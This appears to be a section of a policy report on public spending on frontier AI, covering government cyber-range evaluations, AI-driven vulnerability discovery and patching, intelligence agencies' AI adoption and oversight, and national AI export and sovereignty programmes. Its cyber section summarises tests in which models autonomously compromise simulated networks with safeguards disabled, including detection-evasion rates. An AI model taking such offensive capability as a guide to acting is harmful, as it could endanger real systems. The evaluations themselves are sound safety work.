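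The policy is hard for outsiders to judge because the process is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The clearinghouse, which the White House named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them, and that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold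 Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

British ministers have asked frontier AI companies for joint work on cyber defence as well as early access. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said AI was finding flaws faster than any human team could patch them, and cited Anthropic's Mythos, which in testing had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human direction. He argued that Britain could not protect its critical infrastructure by buying off-the-shelf products, and invited the companies to develop national cyber defences with the government, which would contribute its classified knowledge of threats.

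In the same speech he announced £90 million, though very little of it appears to be for frontier AI. The UK Government (2026) says the money will be spent over three years, through existing schemes, on cyber resilience, including that of small and medium-sized businesses. Funding for AI came later. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, will supply the platform and intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. SecurityWeek quotes the head of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, promising cyber defence at "machine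 speed".

Britain's early access turned out to be fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. By 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that pre-release testing would continue after what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes as a White House hold. Even an ally with a respected testing institute could thus lose early access because of a decision in Washington, which helps explain why Jarvis wanted a partnership and not just a preview.

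### What the tests measure

AISI, a government directorate, has produced the best public evidence of what the models can do. It tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can try to break into without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to complete a range modelled on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

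AISI then built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so ordinary customers may not be able to get the same results.

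This evidence is far better than the productivity claims for the Pentagon's Maven system. The models faced the same task, success was unambiguous, and the newest models completed it while an older one could not. The evidence also concerns frontier models specifically, since no narrow tool explains the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Cyber ranges are still simulations, and another evaluator, Irregular, tested the model on separate tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in both network attack and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, and the model failed to attack fully hardened targets. Careful defence apparently still works, which is a reason to spend on ordinary security as well as on AI.

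Governments also test models from rival countries. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American evaluation of a Chinese model. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model can build a working attack from a vulnerability it has been given. Such tests help officials estimate what capabilities attackers may soon have, even when the officials have no say over the model's release.

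The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Neither measure requires a frontier model, although most organisations patch far more slowly than that.

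### From finding flaws to fixing them

The number of known flaws has risen along with the models' scores. Security researchers list publicly known flaws as CVEs in a shared catalogue. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026 by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

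Because the total number of flaws has doubled, that steady share means attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many. This is hard to reconcile with Martin's report that British experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Perhaps attackers are using a wider range of flaws in about the same number of attacks. It may also be too early to tell, since victims often discover a break-in months later.

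Software companies have shown that repair can speed up too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But Microsoft owns its code, pays the engineers who repair it and controls the system that delivers updates. Much of the world's shared software is open source, and the people who maintain it are often volunteers.

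Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws in code it does not own by November 2026, but few were listed as fixed. Since April 2026 the company has given selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. It also reports some of its own findings to open-source projects and tracks them in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November, when Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had published 7,349 of them. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the published findings. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic withdrew another 419, which left 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of the remaining findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.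 Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

Maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. This is a fairer measure than the share of all 37,966 findings, about 0.6%, because most findings are unchecked candidates and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. The 4% share is low and was hardly improving. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes.

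The ledger also undercounts repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later company figure of 629 confirmed patches. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. This work could be the most productive part of Glasswing, but outsiders cannot measure it.

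The quality of the findings is also in dispute. External reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they examined, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. Both results could be accurate. The curl reports came through a new service that leaves the checking to maintainers, while the 94.2% describes candidates that reviewers had already examined. Curl is also only one project, so the sample is small.

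VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, interprets almost every number as a failure, but some could be read more favorably. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed dangerous flaws in time. VulnCheck attributes the jump in duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first. If so, Anthropic deserves less credit, but the software is just as safe. It would also mean that attackers could have found those flaws.

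### Paying for repair

Many security specialists, including those Todd consulted for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026), think that repair, not discovery, now limits how much safer AI can make software. Anthropic agrees about the first stage of the work, which is reviewing candidate flaws. It says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidates but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers then have to write and test a patch, and users have to install it, which may be the slowest stage. Martin reports the NCSC's finding that even hackers with links to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch.

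Automating the defenders' work is difficult for reasons that better models may not remove. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument of Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. An automated system gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds, but often gets none when a defensive change does. Defenders also make their changes on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon concluded that organisations cannot yet rely on AI agents for defence, although his agency is spending £60 million on them.

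Six weeks later the NCSC said in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can change them, but added that this advantage was not guaranteed and would take investment. The two positions can both be true if defenders have the advantage but need longer to use it. In Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, Horne similarly expects AI-assisted discovery to do good in the long run if technology suppliers use the tools themselves.

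So the bottleneck can be a reason to spend public money if the money goes to repair. The spillover argument for public money is strong here, because everyone who uses a piece of open-source software benefits from a patch, whoever pays for it. Yet the grants in Trump's order are for vulnerability detection. Britain's new £70 million centre will also look for flaws, and the first phase of Cyber Shield will detect and block attacks. Project DROMOS, a British trial of frontier AI on government networks, found "hundreds of potential security issues", but Martin does not say how many the government repaired. A British proposal, now due for consultation, would make technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. This may be a cheaper route, because it would give suppliers a reason to pay for repairs themselves.

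DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on repairing software flaws through its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Competing teams built systems that found and patched flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs so that they could score the results exactly. After the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the seven finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, in an average of 45 minutes and at about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Prizes across the contest totalled $29.5 million.

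The challenge is a rare case in which outsiders can reasonably estimate what public funding added. DARPA rewarded teams for patching flaws as well as finding them, and the finalists released their systems as open source, which a company selling a security product would have little reason to do. Public money plausibly produced these tools, or at least made them available earlier and to more people. But commercial developers built the language models inside them, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access. The challenge also had no comparison group, and private researchers were already working on automated discovery. Eight months after the final, Mythos Preview was finding flaws on a much larger scale, and there is no sign that it needed the contest to do so. Getting a patch past an automatic check is also easier than getting a maintainer to accept it.

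### Flaws in cryptography

Security flaws take longest to fix when they lie in a mathematical method that thousands of programs share. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break the main methods that now protect internet traffic. Governments are therefore moving to lattice cryptography, whose security depends on how hard it is to find certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The change takes years because it affects nearly every connected device.

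On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an unreleased Claude model, as The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. If such an attack worked on the systems in use, making the keys somewhat longer might not restore a comfortable security margin.

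*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards that use lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new methods. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC distinguished Anthropic's papers from unpublished discoveries about the cryptography in use today. Those discoveries had led American officials that week to urge a faster switch to the new methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

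The episode supports the case for giving governments early access, but also shows its limits. A warning before publication lets officials check their standards privately, but 30 days' notice is of little help when a replacement takes years. The episode also illustrates a division of labour between a private company, which found the result, and NIST, the public agency that had already set the standards and could tell users within days whether to keep relying on them.

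### How much of this public money produced

Among the official reasons for funding frontier AI, cybersecurity is the one where the models' abilities are best demonstrated. Government testers have measured these abilities repeatedly, and large software suppliers have used the models to help fix record numbers of flaws. The public benefit is much less certain, because attackers are gaining the same skills and no study has yet compared successful attacks on hospitals, banks or ministries with what would have happened without AI.

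Public money produced only a small part of the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models for a commercial market, and Anthropic doesn't charge the open-source projects it scans. On the public record, governments mainly contributed independent tests, the systems from DARPA's contest, cryptographic standards and some coordination. The NSA may have contributed more in secret, and the whole field builds on decades of publicly funded computer science. But no government had to finance Mythos or GPT-6 Astra to get this capability. The evidence supports government funding for the work the companies have left undone, above all repairing software that nobody owns.

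## Intelligence

Intelligence agencies say they want AI because they collect far more data than their staff can analyse. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, says it receives more than its human analysts can process. The NSA has the same problem with intercepted calls and messages. In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief predicted that AI would get through tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). American agencies have published some counts of AI projects and users, but apparently no measurements of how much time AI saves their analysts or whether it makes their reports more accurate.

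### From an intercepted call to a finished report

The civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) wrote in a request for NSA records that the agency may use AI to select new targets as well as to process what it intercepts. For example, before the NSA can intercept a phone call in which two foreign officials discuss a missile shipment, someone has to decide whose calls to collect.

AI may also make some collection harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI is undermining the security of electronic communications, so old techniques such as the dead drop (leaving material in a hidden place for someone else to pick up) will regain their value. Weaker security would make it harder for the CIA to communicate with its sources, though it might help the NSA intercept other people's communications.

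Software then turns the call into text, identifies the speakers and translates what they said. The NSA was using AI for language processing long before today's frontier models, and the CIA's recent AI projects also covered translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. A large language model can make better use of context, for example to work out that "the furniture" in one call means the missiles in another. It can also produce a fluent but wrong translation, and a reader who does not know the language will probably miss the error.

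Once a call is translated, an analyst still has to find it among many others. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher described an older way of sorting documents. A trained person reads some of them and marks which ones matter, and a model learns from those marks to rank the rest. This doesn't require a frontier model, but a frontier model is more flexible because an analyst can describe in ordinary language what to look for, even on a subject that nobody has sorted before.

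Suppose, for illustration, that 100 messages in a million matter, and that a model flags 95 of them along with 1% of the rest. Analysts then have about 10,100 messages to read instead of a million, although fewer than one in a hundred of those is important. The model misses the other five important messages, and a random check of 10,000 rejected messages would probably find none of them. To learn how much the model misses, the agency would have to plant known messages or rerun old cases in which it knows what mattered.

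The agencies' plans depend on frontier models most at the next stage, when an analyst works out what the call means. By 2024, thousands of CIA analysts were using a tool similar to ChatGPT for public and commercially available material (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgements, edit them and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Yet drafting a key judgement is a good part of the thinking, and an analyst who starts from a model's draft may never consider an explanation that the draft left out. Ellis also said that AI had recently generated an intelligence report for the first time, though the article does not report how good it was.

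The minister or commander who receives the finished report needs to know how much of it a person has checked. NGA's director said in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, that the agency puts a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on products made without human involvement. Imagery is a sensible place to start because a doubtful reader can ask to see the picture, while a machine-generated interpretation of what two officials meant is much harder to check.

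### Trump's memorandum and the one it replaced

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the agencies to adopt AI faster. He predicted that AI would be among the most transformative technologies in the history of American national security, and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single suppliers.

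Trump gave the agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. He wanted to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. As with early access in cybersecurity, adopting the models requires contracts, security approvals and classified computers, but no public money for developing them. The dispute with Anthropic made the demand for several vendors more urgent. Ellis said his agency could not let "the whims of a single company" decide how it uses AI. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, went further, saying "we want access to all models" in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

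The computing sites in the memorandum could cost much more. Trump gave officials 90 days to plan how every national security agency would get enough computing power, including high-security sites for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a range for testing AI. He named no sum, and the plan depends on funding from Congress. Building for future systems requires guessing what they will be able to do, so this part of the policy relies more on expected returns than buying today's models does.

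Trump barred the agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. He also ordered a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the rules may stay secret.

Much of this was already policy. Biden (2024) warned in October's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that the country risked losing ground to competitors if it did not use AI with "responsible speed". He also told agencies to build, where appropriate, facilities that could run frontier AI for intelligence analysis. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz finds "more continuity than change".

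The two presidents differ more over checks. Biden made a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for safety tests, although agencies could also run their own. Trump told the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, to write standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued with Biden's memorandum, prohibited some uses of AI, including suppressing free speech (Axios, 2024). It marked others as "high-impact" and set minimum practices for managing their risks. Trump also banned AI censorship, but he rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance".

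### What the Senate committee wants to know

Congress authorises intelligence spending in an annual bill, and the fiscal 2027 version has eleven sections on AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains each of them. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, an early step towards it becoming law.

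Several sections cover how the intelligence agencies use AI. The agencies' chief AI officer would review how they label information that AI has generated or altered, and whether their access controls are adequate for AI agents. Without adequate controls, an agent searching on an analyst's behalf might open files that the analyst has no right to see. The DNI would have to tell Congress about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. The DNI would also review how agencies use AI to choose targets for lethal strikes, and require labels on AI outputs that inform those choices. IARPA, the agencies' research arm, would study how their use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation.

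These are mostly controls on risk. In its public summary of the eleven sections, the committee never asks the agencies to measure whether AI has saved time or improved their judgements. The closest it comes is encouraging the CIA to use AI to declassify records faster from the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies. Historians could see how quickly those records were released, but not what the software had wrongly withheld.

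### Why outsiders can test so little

The government publishes its intelligence budget as two totals, one for the National Intelligence Program and one for the Military Intelligence Program. For fiscal year 2027, it requested $81.9 billion for the national program (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026), compared with the $73.3 billion Congress provided for 2025 (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025). It requested another $50 billion for the military program (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

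Neither total shows AI's share, which could be a tenth of the combined request or a hundredth. A tenth would be about $13 billion, more than twice the roughly $5.9 billion of open federal AI spending that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. A hundredth would be less than a quarter of that open spending.

The figures on use are not much more informative. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, the agency's director, Ratcliffe (2026), reported nearly 400 acquisitions in six months under a new process meant to replace one that often took three years. That figure covers technology in general, and the speed of the purchases does not show whether they were the right ones. NGA had 20,000 active users of its version of Maven in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025).

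Agencies keep most of their successes secret and choose which ones to describe. Ratcliffe credited the CIA with the intelligence behind the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and with a "technology-enabled search" for an airman shot down over Iran. AI may have helped in both cases, but he did not say so. Even someone with full access would struggle to confirm some successes, because a good warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right.

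The agencies also assess their own tools. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the achievements of its Maven software. The agency is well placed to judge this because it has the images and its staff suffer if the software fails, but it also has a budget to defend. According to a lawsuit that the ACLU (2024) filed to obtain NSA records, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Pentagon had found basic gaps in how the NSA tracked its AI capabilities. The NSA later completed studies and plans but did not publish them. In Lassiter's *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, an exchange over another records request, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that the requested documents existed.

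Officials can show few results, so they often base their arguments on what AI may become. Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to liken the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons". Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive but that the CIA was preparing for it. The agencies may well have excellent results that they cannot publish, but taxpayers have no way to tell.

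### The surveillance objection

Agencies want to overcome their shortage of readers, but that shortage has also protected privacy, because much of what they hold about people they are not investigating goes unread. The ACLU points out that the NSA often collects the messages of people in the United States. A model that could read everything could also search and connect those messages.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump withdrew the 2024 framework without replacing it with anything comparable. It also objects that he refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law protects other people in the country too.

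EPIC's objection to the wording is weaker than its objection to the missing framework. A memorandum cannot repeal anyone's legal rights, and Trump's ban on unlawful surveillance makes no exception for noncitizens. But that ban only repeats the law, whereas officials could learn in advance from the framework which uses were forbidden and which needed extra care. EPIC wrote four days after Trump signed the memorandum, before the new governance policy was due, so its criticism applies to the memorandum and not necessarily to the rules that follow.

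Kosiba said the NSA's use of AI would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that it complied with the law, according to ExecutiveGov. That is reassuring for a finished report, which a lawyer can read before it goes out. It is less reassuring when AI sorts material, because an agency with too few people to read the material also has too few to check all of the model's sorting.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is more sympathetic to the memorandum than EPIC is and thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. But Nguyen argues that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance, and wants Congress to put the limits into law. The Senate bill would set one such limit by prohibiting the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons, with or without AI. Five Republican senators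 welcomed the change as a response to abuses they attribute to the Biden administration. The ban would apply only to that office, not to the NSA or the FBI.

### What lawmakers with access could check

The bill's classified annex sets out how much money each activity may receive, and Senate rules allow any senator to read it. Members of the committee could find out what the agencies spend on AI, read their inspectors' reports and ask what became of the reports that AI wrote. They could also request a test in which two teams of analysts work through the same old case, one with a frontier model and one with older software, and reviewers who know how the case ended score both. To check privacy, inspectors could examine a sample of search logs to see how often a model had retrieved Americans' messages, and why.

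Members rely on the agencies to tell them what exists, so the advance notice of novel uses would be valuable. The majority also controls the agenda. Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex about activities that worried him, but the chairman ruled that he had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee voted 9 to 8 to set aside his appeal. Wyden says he submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, partly because of the activities. Their published dissent does not say what the activities are or whether any involve AI.

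## Economic competition and dependence on foreign suppliers

Politicians who promise to win the AI race may want their country's companies to sell more AI abroad, to keep a rival country from leading, or to avoid relying on a foreign supplier who could cut off access or raise prices. Official statements mix these aims. In the opening quotation of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump refers within a few lines to the global balance of power, new industries and "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

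Each aim calls for a different kind of spending. Winning export markets takes loans for foreign buyers, quick export licences and diplomats who promote sales, and the government recovers much of the money if the buyers repay. Holding back a rival costs the treasury little, since it mostly takes licensing officers and inspectors, but companies lose sales. Avoiding dependence is usually the most expensive, because the government pays for capacity that foreign companies already offer, often at a lower price. This spending can look wasteful until foreign supply is disrupted.

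The aims can also conflict. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes export licences that American officials approved between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records do not confirm that any chips arrived. Each delivery would help American exports but also the rival that Washington wants to hold back. Supporters of such sales argue that buying American chips keeps China dependent on them and means it buys fewer from its own chipmaker, Huawei.

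Sales to friendly countries raise a milder version of the problem. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, points out that data centres abroad can help other countries develop competitors to American AI. But if the United States refuses to sell, those countries may turn to Chinese suppliers, as many did when they built their 5G networks with Huawei.

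### American exports

The White House's Action Plan proposes selling America's whole AI "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join its AI alliance. It warns that if America does not meet the demand, its allies could become dependent on a foreign adversary's technology. American officials thus consider it dangerous for other countries to rely on Chinese suppliers but treat reliance on American ones as an alliance, though the buyers may see less of a difference.

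The Commerce Department began taking proposals for this programme in April 2026, after a rollout that Axios described as delayed and sometimes confused in *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Groups of companies propose complete packages, and American officials present the approved ones abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit among the main benefits. Companies submitted 78 applications, the department said in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By mid-November it had chosen 33 packages and planned to open another round on 30 November for companies with a specific foreign deal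 in view, the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

The main doubt about the AI Exports Program is whether it will produce deals that would not have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, needs little help finding customers. CNAS expects demand for AI chips to exceed supply in the near term. While that is the case, promoting exports mostly changes where the chips go, not how many Nvidia sells.

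American credit could still be useful if it changes where chips go. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei sell cloud computing in emerging markets for less than Western companies do, so credit might decide a contract there. It would matter much less in the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to export advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar can pay for the chips but needed permission from Washington to get them.

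The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Congress responded with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in America, far more public money than promoting exports requires.

### National programmes compared

The table lists several governments' stated aims and the amount of funding for them. The last column is a judgement about which aim the spending mostly serves.

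| Programme | Stated aim | Money | Aim the spending mostly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan (2025) and exports programme | Worldwide use of American AI; keeping advanced chips from adversaries | No budget of its own; federal credit and faster licences | Exports, and holding back a rival |
| China: AI Plus (2025), chip and AI funds | AI throughout the economy; self-reliance in core technologies | 344 billion yuan chip fund (2024); 60 billion yuan AI fund (2025) | Adoption at home, and avoiding dependence |
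| European Union: seven gigafactories | "Tech sovereignty"; catching up with America and China | About €30 billion planned, €10 billion of it public; about €1 billion committed by July 2026 | Avoiding dependence |
| Britain: Sovereign AI Unit | British capability in selected parts of AI | Up to £500 million | Partial independence, and support for local firms |
| South Korea: sovereign AI investment | Control of the full stack | $75 billion announced, public and private | Avoiding dependence |
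| India: IndiaAI Mission | Computing for researchers and start-ups; local-language AI | About $1.25 billion over five years | Access for local firms |
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Public supercomputers; cheaper computing for firms | C$2 billion | Access for local firms |
| United Arab Emirates: data centres with American partners | Sovereign AI through foreign partnerships | $200 billion commitment | Investment and influence |

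The money column mixes different kinds of commitment. The Chinese funds buy shares, which may gain or lose value, whereas Canada's programme mostly pays for computing. The Korean and Emirati figures are intentions. The column is therefore useful for comparing ambitions but not for ranking governments by what they have spent.

The EU has announced far more public money for AI gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres, than it appears to have committed. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission is offering €10 billion to companies that build them and hopes to attract another €20 billion in private investment. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money committed at only about €1 billion. Both the €10 billion and €1 billion figures can be right if most of the public share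 has still to come from national governments or later EU budgets. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan (2026) in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*.

Each gigafactory is to hold at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the AI data centres now running in the EU. McNeil counts 19 such centres in the EU's network, so seven gigafactories would multiply its capacity by about two and a half. This will not close the gap with America. The whole plan would cost about $34 billion, roughly 5% of the $660 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centres, according to CNAS. In November 2026, Commission president Ursula von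 der Leyen put the cost of Europe's wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

British ministers have a narrower goal. Chatham House, in a comparison of national strategies for sovereign AI (AI under a state's own control), judges that entirely homegrown AI is neither economically nor practically realistic for Britain. The government divides computing power into what it owns or allocates itself, what private companies run in Britain, and what it can use through partners abroad. This lets it keep the most sensitive work at home and buy the rest, which is much cheaper than duplicating everything.

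South Korea's lead strategist wants a "full-stack" system in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. Officials apply this standard more strictly to models than to chips. In January 2026 they dropped the internet company Naver from a national contest to build a Korean model because its entry reused a component from China's Alibaba, even though the contestants relied on Nvidia chips.

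The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but few AI companies of their own. The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to the United States and will host OpenAI's first Stargate data centre outside the United States. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN stresses independence and Arabic-language models, while Huawei's cloud business serves the Saudi government. Using both American and Chinese suppliers may be safer than relying on only one, but it still leaves a country dependent on foreign technology.

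### Whether China wants AGI or better factories

The American argument for racing China is much weaker if Beijing is not racing for AGI, and China's main policy documents put industrial use and independence from foreign suppliers well ahead of any such race. The best-known targets in AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025, are for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% of users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In its recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for AI Plus across the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software.

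Scholars disagree about why China promotes the use of AI in industry. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think China is pursuing AGI seriously, by routes that Americans tend to overlook. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they described a plan to put AI into the city's industry, commerce and administration, where it could learn from real-world data and become more general. If they are right, industrial use is partly a path to AGI, and an official who talks only about factories may also be interested in AGI.

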